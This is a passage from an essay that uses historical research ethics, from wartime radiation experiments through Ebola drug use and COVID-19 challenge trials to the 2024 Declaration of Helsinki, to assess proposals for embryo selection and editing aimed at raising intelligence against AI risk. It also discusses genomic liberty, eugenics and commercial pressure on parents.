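Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of them after the war ended. From 1963, researchers in Oregon and Washington irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners to measure the effect on fertility. ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate radiation experiments, found that the researchers had told some of the men too little about the risk of cancer, or told them too late. It also found that most of the prisoners had volunteered for the money.

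Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the war. Susan Lederer's *Subjected to Science* (1995) describes American experiments on orphans, prisoners and patients from the 1890s onwards, and the protests they caused. The Public Health Service began its study of untreated syphilis in black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1932 and continued it until 1972. ACHRE thought it unfair to condemn researchers before about 1970 merely for using prisoners, because so few people objected at the time. Some of Beecher's critics went further and said research was too new to have had proper rules. Rothman replied that neither the experiments nor the ethics was new, and that outsiders would not have been so shocked if standards had been that crude.

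Researchers were therefore willing, even before the war, to use people who could not easily refuse. The war made such research much larger and better funded, and gave researchers a respectable reason for it. Later events, such as the Korean War and the arms race with the Soviet Union, gave them new reasons, so we cannot know how much of what they did in 1963 was due to the attitudes of 1943.

### If the danger from AI passed

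American research rules became stricter only gradually. In 1962 Congress required consent in most tests of new drugs. From 1966 the Public Health Service funded research on people only if a committee had reviewed it first, but experiments on prisoners continued. After newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Congress set up a national commission, which reported on prison research in 1976. Federal rules soon ended most of that research, about thirty years after the war.

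A government that relaxed its rules on embryo editing because of AI might find it just as hard to restore them. Clinics would have trained staff and bought equipment, and parents would have begun to expect the service. Edited children who did well would make editing easier to defend, as the success of primaquine did for the research at Stateville. That might be reasonable if editing had become safe by then. But if the government had accepted a higher risk only because of AI, that risk would no longer be justified once the danger had passed, and people who profited from editing would have little reason to point this out.

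A law that expired on a fixed date would help, although Congress could renew it. The law would also have to define the end of the danger, because experts could argue for decades about whether AI had become safe, whereas everyone knew when Japan had surrendered.

### Who would bear the risk

Soldiers and prisoners bore risks for other people during the war, but they were adults and had a little say in it. A Stateville prisoner, for example, could decline to sign. An unborn child cannot volunteer for genetic editing or withdraw from it. At twenty, she could refuse further medical checks but could not undo the edits.

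Advocates can answer that her parents would decide for her, as parents do when a sick child enters a drug trial. That is a good reply when the child stands to gain more than she risks, but a poor one when her parents accept extra danger to her for the sake of humanity. Researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York had the parents' permission when they infected disabled children with hepatitis. Beecher included the study in his list and wrote that nobody has a right "to risk an injury to one person for the benefit of others", as The New York Review of Books recounts. Critics also said the parents had agreed under pressure, because for a time the overcrowded school admitted new children only to the research unit.

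Fear of AI could also put pressure on parents. A couple who believed that AI would soon kill everyone might accept a genetic edit they would otherwise think too dangerous, and feel they were protecting their child. But editing one child would hardly change the chance that AI kills her, so she would bear the extra risk almost entirely for other people's benefit.

Her children would bear some of the risk too. If a laboratory had made 150 edits spread across her chromosomes, it would be almost impossible for any child she conceived to inherit none of them. Most of the intended changes would be variants that millions of people already carry, so they are less worrying than unintended errors, which would be new and which she could pass on long after the emergency had ended. She could avoid passing on an error by using IVF and testing her embryos, but only if somebody had already found it. The Stateville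 doctors could keep track of almost all their subjects because the men were locked up. Edited people would be free to move away and stop responding, so researchers might never learn of a fault that appeared late in life or in the next generation.

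## Relaxed research rules in the Ebola and COVID-19 epidemics

In the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists argued in public about relaxing the rules and published their conditions in advance, whereas the doctors at Stateville and in Guatemala had mostly decided in private how much risk other people should bear. These two cases are the best precedents for the emergency argument, because the dangers were clear and most of the people who took the risks either stood to benefit or had volunteered.

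### Untested drugs for Ebola

In August 2014 Ebola, a virus that often kills by causing organ failure, was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. AFP's *'Ethical' to use experimental drugs in Ebola fight* (2014) reported 1,848 infections and 1,013 deaths. Doctors had no licensed vaccine or treatment, partly because companies had seen no profit in developing one. A few drugs had worked in animals, including ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies. Two American aid workers had just received it, and both recovered.

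On 11 August the World Health Organization (WHO) consulted 12 advisers in a three-hour conference call. According to WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014), they agreed unanimously that doctors could offer patients drugs never tested in humans, and acknowledged that this departed from normal drug regulation.

They attached conditions. A drug had to have proved safe and effective in animals, particularly primates. Doctors had to tell patients how little anyone knew about it, and patients could refuse it. If a patient was too ill to decide, doctors could ask the family or the community. Using the drugs could not take staff or money away from isolating patients and tracing their contacts, which had ended earlier outbreaks. Doctors had to share their results, and researchers had to run the best trials that the circumstances allowed.

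The high death rate made the gamble reasonable for a patient. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a 55% chance of dying, and that a drug saves a quarter of those who would otherwise die but kills 5% of the rest. The chance of death becomes

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.5875 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44,

or 44%. For a healthy person, the same drug would simply add a 5% chance of death.

The duty to offer a drug could conflict with the duty to test it, since a doctor who gives it to every patient has no untreated patients for comparison. Some doctors thought it wrong to withhold a possible treatment from people who were so likely to die. But the Ebola drug ZMapp was very scarce, and drawing lots for the few doses is fair and also lets doctors compare treated and untreated patients.

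A randomized trial of ZMapp began in March 2015, when the epidemic was already fading, and recruited only 72 of the 200 patients it needed. Of the 71 with usable results, 8 of 36 who received ZMapp died (22%), compared with 13 of 35 who received only ordinary care (37%). The researchers put the probability that ZMapp helped at about 91%, short of the 97.5% they had required in advance.

A better answer came during the next large epidemic, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From November 2018 a trial called PALM randomly assigned 681 patients to one of four treatments. About 50% of the patients who received ZMapp died, as did 53% of those who received the antiviral remdesivir and about 35% of those who received either of two newer antibody treatments. The researchers stopped the comparison early so that every patient could have one of the better treatments.

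If doctors had settled on ZMapp because of the results in monkeys and the two recoveries, they might never have learned that other treatments saved more lives. So the panel's insistence on trials mattered at least as much as its permission to use the drugs. A vaccine trial in Guinea in 2015 also succeeded. Researchers vaccinated some groups of contacts immediately and others three weeks later. Starting ten days after the groups were assigned, nobody vaccinated in the immediate groups fell ill, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups.

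### Standards of evidence in a pandemic

Many of the hundreds of COVID-19 studies registered in the first months of 2020 were too small or badly designed to settle anything. London and Kimmelman (2020) argued in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* that a crisis does not excuse such studies. Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, told Technology Networks that research exceptionalism means making exceptions to established standards of design, ethics and reporting (*Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*). He told Contagion that he had expected the pandemic to worsen the usual faults of medical research, but had been struck by how readily people excused them.

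London and Kimmelman argue that urgency makes good evidence more valuable. Patients and hospitals act on the results of a weak study, which also uses up volunteers and staff that a better study needs. According to McGill University's *Crises are no excuse for lowering standards of clinical research* (2020), they called rigorous research "the most efficient way to clarify the causal relationships" that doctors hope to exploit. According to a passage quoted in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020), they also wanted regulators to bring hospitals together in large trials and to avoid emergency authorization of treatments with no established benefit.

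Events soon supported them. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients on little evidence. It withdrew the authorization in June, after RECOVERY, a large and rigorous British trial, had found that the drug did not save lives. Also in June, about three months after it started, RECOVERY showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%.

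One counterargument is that a dying patient cannot wait for a trial. London and Kimmelman can answer that patients lose nothing by joining a trial while nobody knows whether the drug helps. This is convincing when doctors are truly unsure, but less so when a drug has worked well in animals and the disease kills most of its victims. Another counterargument is that good trials may be impossible where hospitals are overwhelmed, as many were in West Africa. The late start of the ZMapp trial supports this, though it also suggests that researchers should have had a plan ready before the outbreak.

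A third counterargument is that officials often have to act before the evidence is good. They do, and acting on a guess is sensible when the measure is cheap and harmless, but they can still test the guess. Vaccine makers sped up development without dropping the tests. They ran stages of testing side by side and built production lines before they knew the results, so governments and companies risked money instead of patients.

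### The proposal to infect volunteers

London and Kimmelman wanted to protect the quality of evidence. To get good evidence sooner, other researchers proposed relaxing the limits on risk to participants.

In a vaccine's final trial, researchers normally give thousands of people either the vaccine or a dummy injection, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) suggested replacing this trial with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. After the usual early safety studies, about 100 people would receive the vaccine or a dummy injection and then a dose of the virus. Researchers would then vaccinate at least 3,000 others to look for short-term side effects. Peter Smith, an epidemiologist, had been on WHO's Ebola panel.

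They thought the plan could save several months. They cited a forecast that 20 million people might die that year even with measures to slow the virus, so a short delay could lead to many thousands more deaths. They compared the volunteers to volunteer firefighters and people who donate an organ to a relative, whom society allows to take risks for others because they are adults who understand what they are doing.

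They also proposed ways to keep the risk low. Volunteers would be healthy, aged 20 to 45, and living where they were likely to catch the virus anyway. Doctors would watch them closely and guarantee them the best care. A treatment might exist by then, and the vaccine might protect some of them. Volunteering could therefore add little risk compared with staying at home, or even reduce it.

Critics replied in *Back to WHAT?* that so little was known about the long-term effects of the virus that even a COVID-19 researcher could not give properly informed consent. Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that researchers need some expectation that a vaccine will reach people sooner, since the mere possibility does not justify the risk.

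### The British trial

*Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Williams, Craig and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the eight criteria WHO published in May 2020 for COVID-19 challenge trials. Researchers needed a strong scientific reason, and benefits that could reasonably be expected to outweigh the risks, compared with other methods. They had to consult the public, coordinate with regulators and funders, choose a suitable site, and select participants in a way that limited risk. A specialized independent committee had to review the plan, and the consent process had to be rigorous.

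Britain set up such a committee with 18 members, six of them lay people. Its organizers included some members with no experience of challenge trials, to reduce bias in favour of the method. The committee reviewed the screening of volunteers separately from their deliberate infection, which it approved in February 2021.

The British trial began on 6 March 2021. Britain had authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, after a conventional trial of about 43,000 people, so the first argument for challenge trials, that they would bring vaccines sooner, largely no longer applied. The trial aimed to find the smallest dose of virus that would infect at least half of the volunteers, so that later trials could compare new vaccines and treatments. It did not test a vaccine itself.

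Vaccines also changed the risk calculation. Eyal and his co-authors had assumed that many volunteers would catch the virus anyway. By June 2021 every adult in England could book a vaccination, so a young person who stayed out of the trial would probably have been vaccinated before being exposed to the virus.

*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which researchers put drops of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had not been vaccinated or knowingly infected. The volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 17 days and received up to £4,565. The researchers left out two who turned out to have developed antibodies before the trial began. Of the other 34 volunteers, 18 became infected. One had no symptoms, the rest had mild illness, and nobody needed extra oxygen or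 hospital treatment.

Some harms lasted longer. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a talk by Christopher Chiu, who led the trial. He said that nearly all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell, which had returned or greatly improved within six months. Compared with their own scores before the trial, the infected volunteers also did slightly worse than the uninfected ones on tests of memory and reasoning. Trender and his colleagues had expected this difference to disappear within a year, but it was still there. None of the volunteers noticed a lasting problem, and a group of 34 is too small for a precise estimate. Still, this is the kind of lasting effect that the critics had said nobody could predict.

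The trial did show when rapid home tests were reliable, by measuring how quickly the virus multiplied, and Chiu said this influenced British policy on how often people should test. When other researchers later questioned the ethics of the trial, Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, replied that they had followed WHO's criteria, consulted the public and published their reasons in advance. That is a fair defence of the trial as it was run, but the trial could no longer be justified by the millions of lives cited in the original argument.

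Even with adult volunteers, government money and experienced researchers, almost a year passed between the proposal and the first infection. Regulators at the 2025 symposium said challenge trials could not yet replace large field trials for dengue vaccines. The proposal might have saved less time than Eyal and his co-authors hoped, even if the government had accepted it at once.

### The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki

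In October 2024 the World Medical Association, which represents doctors' associations from around the world, revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its main statement of research ethics. While preparing the revision it held a meeting in Tokyo on research in emergencies and pandemics, according to its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The resulting paragraph, which the American Medical Association (2024) lists among the additions, states that people may urgently need new knowledge and treatments in a public health emergency, but that "it remains essential to uphold the ethical principles in this Declaration".

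Like the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) lets researchers accept more risk when more is at stake. But it never lets the search for knowledge take precedence over the rights of participants. People who cannot consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or if its risks and burdens are minimal.

The declaration also covers unproven treatments outside trials, such as the first doses of ZMapp. A doctor may try one to restore a patient's health or relieve suffering if approved treatments are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must get consent and expert advice, and researchers should then study the treatment.

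The Ebola panel's conditions fit these rules well, and so does a challenge trial with consenting adults. Embryo editing for intelligence does not fit the rule on unproven treatments, because the child would have no illness to treat. If we count the future child as a participant, her parents could consent for her only if the edits were likely to benefit her or carried minimal risk, and nobody could show either for the first children with 150 edits.

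The declaration is a professional code and does not prove that an emergency can never override consent. An advocate could say its drafters had epidemics in mind and never considered extinction. But they were revising it after a pandemic that had killed millions, and still decided that greater urgency does not weaken participants' rights.

### Which features embryo selection and editing would share

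Five features helped to make the relaxations in these epidemics defensible, though neither case had all of them in full.

| Feature | Ebola drugs | British challenge trial | Embryo selection for AI safety | Embryo editing for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger already visible | Yes | Yes | No, the catastrophe is a forecast | No, the catastrophe is a forecast |
| Informed adult volunteers | Mostly, and patients who could not consent stood to benefit | Yes | The parents, but not the child | The parents, but not the child |
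| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not required in the United States | Possible, but blocked in the United States |
| Limited duration | Yes | Yes, apart from any lasting harm | The programme could stop at any time | No, the changes are inherited |
| Results in time | Mainly for the next epidemic | Too late for the first vaccines | Unlikely, and the gains are small | Unlikely |

Advocates can fairly object to the requirement that the danger be visible, because there might be no survivors if a superintelligence escaped control. Strong evidence that a catastrophe was coming could be enough. But an epidemic also lets researchers test a remedy by comparing deaths among people who do and don't receive it. Even a correct forecast of an AI catastrophe would not show whether enhanced researchers could prevent it.

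Timing is a harder problem for enhancement than it was for the epidemics. The trials that came too late for most patients in West Africa helped patients in Congo four years later, and a challenge trial held too late to test the first vaccines could still help test the next ones. An enhanced cohort, whose first members would probably start work in the 2050s, could not help if a fatal AGI came first.

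Independent review is the easiest feature to provide. A government could copy Britain's committee, approve each stage separately, and appoint some members who do not already fear AI. In the United States, Congress would first have to lift the ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Editing an embryo for intelligence differs from both precedents mainly because the child would neither need the intervention nor have consented to it. Unconscious Ebola patients had not consented either, but they were likely to die without treatment. Challenge volunteers agreed to take part, though they gained little from it. Trials on consenting adults, with small groups treated one after another and a pause if anyone came to harm, would be much closer to Britain's challenge studies.

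Embryo selection exposes the child to far less risk, so the rules that matter for it are mainly those that London and Kimmelman defend. Companies already sell predictions of IQ without having shown that selection leads to more intelligent children. A trial could test this by randomly assigning consenting couples having IVF to receive either their healthy embryo with the highest score or a healthy embryo chosen at random. Psychologists would then test the children at about age ten. If selection adds 5 IQ points, a trial with about 140 children in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Children born in 2028 could be tested in 2038, long before an enhanced cohort could start work.

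## Parental choice and state programmes

A trial like that would need only a few hundred willing couples. Raising enough enhanced people to affect the danger from AI would take far more, and a government that feared AI might not want to wait for volunteers. Benson-Tilsen wants to leave the decision to parents and keep the state almost entirely out of it.

### Genomic liberty

*The principle of genomic liberty* (2026) proposes that parents have a right to choose the genomes of their children. It compares this right to freedom of speech, because a person can think a particular choice immoral and still believe that the state should not forbid it. It also states that its author knows next to nothing about law and expects his opinions to change.

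The right has six exceptions. A government could restrict genetic choices that

- are clearly very unsafe;
- remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy or conscience;
- do extreme harm to other people, for example by making a child very likely to become a psychopath;
- copy somebody's DNA without consent, as in cloning a stranger;
- come from parents too mentally impaired to judge them; or
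- leave the child permanently unable to tell others how they feel.

The last exception matters because Benson-Tilsen relies on the children to say whether their parents chose well. If many people with a trait said they would rather not have it, later parents, clinics and perhaps governments could change course. This safeguard is sensible but slow, because clinics could repeat a mistake for twenty years before the first children were old enough to object.

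He gives some choices extra protection. No government could require parents to use the technology. Deaf parents could choose to have a deaf child, and parents whose child would otherwise have an expected IQ of 85 could aim for 95. Parents could also make choices meant to give the child a good life, including by raising IQ, or to help the child benefit others, for example through scientific discoveries.

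Protecting choices that benefit others weakens his "motivational firewall". A couple who had an embryo edited so that the child could work on AI safety would be exercising a protected right. Under genomic liberty, the state could not push them into it, but they could still have a child as a means to an end.

The safety exception to genomic liberty could exclude the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Benson-Tilsen's examples of very unsafe choices include traits far outside the human range and large changes that nobody has shown to be safe. Someone a step or two above von Neumann would be at the edge of the human range or beyond it, and there would be no earlier cases to show that 150 edits were safe for the first child to have them. Benson-Tilsen could reply that he means variants that no living person carries, whereas these edits would introduce common ones. Even so, a cautious government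 could forbid such births for years and still claim to respect that liberty.

### Access for everyone

In *Genomic emancipation* (2026), Benson-Tilsen also asks society to invest in the technology until any parents who want it can use it, since a right against interference would not fund it. He imagines that the population would then not split into an enhanced class and everyone else, because anyone who wished could have more able children. He would accept neutral government subsidies, such as vouchers for all parents, but not vouchers only for parents who avoided having an autistic child.

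Israel comes close to equal access to IVF and genetic testing. According to Mother Jones, the country covers both for up to two live births per family, though largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease. Equal access may be harder to achieve elsewhere. According to Boston University's *Will the Past Be Prologue?* (2022), the groups that face the greatest obstacles to good health usually also lack the political and economic power to change health policy.

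Benson-Tilsen accepts that citizens of rich countries would almost certainly get the technology first, and hopes that falling prices would spread it. One critic replied that if, in the meantime, people in rich countries had children whom both they and people in poor countries saw as superior, the resentment would make it harder for governments to cooperate on AI. This is a serious problem for the emergency argument, because the halt that enhancement seems to need depends on that cooperation.

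### Whether parental choice is the opposite of eugenics

In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement can still be eugenics even if nobody is forced. For example, a government that paid light-skinned people to have children would force nobody and prevent no births, but he thinks the policy would still be wrong. He thinks the root of eugenics was the belief that some group can decide which traits are good and should then make sure future children have them. He agrees that some traits, such as intelligence and kindness, are good, but holds that only parents may act on that judgement for their child.

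His rule is stricter than the usual one. It would have forbidden Virginia's sterilization law and also rules out paying intelligent people to have children, which he lists as a method of eugenics. He says a benefit to society, however large, almost never justifies imposing genes on anyone. But he chose his definition of eugenics partly because it separates the historical abuses from the policies he favours. Critics who also object to parents imposing their own idea of a good trait can fairly say that he excludes their objection by definition.

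Benson-Tilsen also observes that eugenicists' fear for the future of their country or race created urgency, which can lead people to abandon liberal principles and compassion. The emergency argument also creates urgency, which is a good reason for his firewall.

Elinson's Wall Street Journal article quotes Hsu as saying that some of the Berkeley rationalists, a community of people who fear AI, are "committed to a long-term eugenics program" to create smarter humans. This is a second-hand description, and Hsu may have used "eugenics" loosely. But by Benson-Tilsen's definition, the plan would be eugenics if the planners, rather than the parents, decided which traits the children should have.

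### A research team, payments and national programmes

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help humanity through the arrival of superintelligence. A small team would not require a birth target for the whole population, but if its members had to be enhanced as embryos, somebody would have to find the parents, choose the embryos and decide which of the grown children to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain who would do this.

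If a government itself raised the team, genomic liberty would not apply, because it protects parents, not states. Benson-Tilsen says international bodies could restrict state-made children as much as they liked, for example to prevent "supersoldiers". They could restrict state-made alignment researchers on the same grounds.

An advocate on a forum about effective charity proposed paying people with desirable traits to have children, and paying egg and sperm donors according to their genetic profiles. The advocate also predicted that countries that refused enhancement would fall far behind, which may be true over several generations. But a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay worried that countries racing to raise intelligence would take too many risks. Each government would have a reason to skip safety tests that its rivals had skipped, as AI companies have now.

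According to Mother Jones, China issued regulations in 2025 that could allow the manipulation of human reproductive cells under the supervision of its health authorities. A rival government could cite these regulations as a reason to start a programme to raise intelligence, although they do not establish one themselves.

### Urgency against consent

Anyone who argues that the danger from AI justifies risking a child's health has to explain why it does not also outweigh parents' freedom. The same reasoning seems to permit paying couples to choose the highest-scoring embryo, setting targets for clinics, or selecting the most useful children for special training. But if parents must remain free to choose however great the danger, too few may choose the large and risky changes the enhancement plan requires.

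Benson-Tilsen avoids the first half of this dilemma because he doesn't make the overriding claim. He writes that if people could change genes only by grievously interfering with reproduction, "we would have to find another way". He is less sure whether parents should be allowed to refuse to prevent a condition that would leave their child permanently unable to communicate. He leans towards letting them refuse, partly because he expects that eventually "more or less everyone will freely choose" to prevent it. His better reason is that people who abhor the technology will tolerate it only if they can be sure nobody will force it on them.

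One reply from advocates who do make the overriding claim is that coercion backfires, as it did in India, where the campaign discredited voluntary family planning. This is a good argument against force but a weaker one against payments and targets, which India had used for years before the police became involved.

Another reply is that a woman's right to refuse IVF is unusually strong because it protects her own body. This explains why a government could not compel people to use the technology even if it let parents take risks with an embryo. But this right does not protect couples already having IVF, because a government could require their clinic to implant the highest-scoring embryo without adding any medical procedure.

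The most hopeful reply is that governments would not need to press anyone, because parents want healthy and able children anyway.

### Whether enough parents would volunteer

American women have about 3.6 million babies a year, more than 2% of them through IVF. If the parents of 1% of all babies chose a method that raised IQ by 30 points, about 5,700 of those 36,000 children would have IQs above 145. Without enhancement, about 4,900 of all the children born in a year would. Private demand could therefore more than double the number of such children, but only if methods this strong existed.

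The evidence about parental demand is mixed. One Silicon Valley matchmaker, who charges up to $500,000, said her clients included three technology executives who all preferred partners from elite universities, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. But Benson-Tilsen has met plenty of people who are unenthusiastic about raising their own child's intelligence or opposed to it. In a Pew Research Center poll, most Americans approved of editing embryos to treat disease, but only about a fifth approved of doing so to raise intelligence. Advocates can answer that parents who use the technology for their child's health may also accept higher intelligence once both are available.

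Timing is a bigger difficulty. Benson-Tilsen expects demand to grow once parents see how healthy and capable the first children are. Parents could reasonably wait for that evidence, but if most waited ten years, most of the cohort would not start work until the 2060s, by which time AGI would be even more likely to have arrived. A government that believed in the emergency would therefore want to hurry the first parents before anyone knew how the children would turn out.

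The number of enhanced children also matters less than what they choose to do. If only one in 10,000 worked on AI safety, 36,000 births a year would eventually add three or four researchers a year. A government could raise that share by offering enhanced adults scholarships and good salaries, but it could already make the same offers to the million or more people with IQs above 145.

### Philosophers on who should decide

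The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that couples have a moral reason to select the child expected to have the best life, a principle he called procreative beneficence. He thought this could justify persuading couples but not coercing them. Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) defended parents' freedom to enhance their children as long as the enhancements did not narrow the lives the children could choose. Agar held that this differs from the old eugenics because the state does not favour one kind of person.

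Benson-Tilsen accepts Savulescu's principle as a moral one but would not write it into law, because people disagree about what a good life is. He has a similar worry about Agar's approach. A list of traits useful in any kind of life might be a good guide for parents, but a government could turn it into an official standard.

Dov Fox, a legal scholar, has argued that liberal principles would support compulsory genetic enhancement. Liberal states make schooling compulsory because general abilities help a child in almost any life. If genetic enhancement could provide such abilities safely and effectively, the same reasoning would apply, which Fox took to be a flaw in the liberal theory. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2011 that if parents have a duty to produce the best child, as Julian Savulescu claims, the result would resemble the old eugenics more than Savulescu admits. Neither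 argument depends on AI, but an AI emergency would strengthen both by giving the state a reason to act beyond the child's interests.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel also objected to voluntary enhancement. He thought that parents who design their children stop accepting them as gifts, and he argued that the ability to choose makes parents responsible for not choosing. For example, others may now blame the parents of a child with Down's syndrome for declining a prenatal test. A legal right to refuse would not protect parents from that blame.

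### Investors, advertising and pressure

Parents can choose only from what companies offer, and investors decide which companies survive. Congress forbids federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private money largely determines the direction of the work in the United States. A few people are funding both AI and a proposed remedy for its risks. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel has funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cathy Tie, and the founder of the embryo-testing company Orchid, and his firm led an early investment in Nucleus. OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed Preventive.

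Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technologies at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she does not trust companies' claims that they will edit only to prevent disease. She thinks their wealthy backers are ultimately interested in intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, who directs the development of therapies at Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, said that the embryo editors' "sole purpose" was to improve babies.

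Urnov offered no proof of what the companies intend, but there is some evidence that their aims may be wider than they say. Brian Armstrong, another backer of Preventive, has publicly imagined clinics that make thousands of eggs from a client's cells, edit the client's favourite embryo and grow it in an artificial womb. According to Center for Genetics and Society's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026), advocacy groups for people with genetic disorders, whom embryo editing is supposed to serve, are not pursuing commercial embryo editing, and many of the groups have ethical concerns about it.

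Benson-Tilsen mentions AI in his fundraising. In *Attend the 2025 Reproductive Frontiers Summit June 10 12*, a conference invitation, he described increasing people's ability to think deeply as the way out of the dangers of AGI, and suggested what a billion dollars could do for the field. This does not breach his firewall, which is meant to protect parents. But investors who fear AI have a reason to pay for improving predictions of IQ before predictions of depression, and parents can use only the predictions that exist.

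Advertising can also influence parents. Benson-Tilsen thinks that eugenicists present genetic choices favourably to encourage people to make them, and that parents need accurate information instead. Another of Nucleus's subway slogans was "Have your best baby", although the company's founder told Mother Jones that there was no universal ideal. Benson-Tilsen also wants clinics to let parents consider traits one by one, because with a single overall score, whoever designed the score makes the real choice.

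Nucleus charges a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF, which many couples cannot afford. Malcolm Collins expects enhancement to make society much less equal but the poor much better off, and compares this to poor Americans now having phones and refrigerators. The comparison is only partly apt, because a refrigerator works equally well whatever the neighbours own, while some benefits of intelligence, such as winning a university place, depend on getting better results than other people.

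That competition could push parents into enhancement they do not want. A commenter gave the example of parents choosing ever taller sons, which leaves nobody better off. The commenter told Benson-Tilsen that Benson-Tilsen's principles seemed to rule out every way of stopping such a race, since he wants the state, genetic counsellors and public opinion to stay out of parents' choices. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the problem was significant and said he was not satisfied with his answers. He suggested strong professional rules for clinics, or a ban if 95% of voters supported it.

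Intelligence differs from height because more intelligent people can also benefit others. But parents would still feel pressure to keep up. That pressure might persuade as many parents to enhance their children as the emergency argument requires, but the argument would then depend on the kind of pressure that Benson-Tilsen wants to prevent.

He also sees a danger that one owner of all the clinics could influence the genes of a whole population. He recommends open research, licensed technology and laws against monopolies, but he told Mother Jones that he had not thought much about how to stop billionaires from taking over the technology. Laws against monopolies would depend on the state, which he distrusts, and would do little if several competing companies had the same investors.
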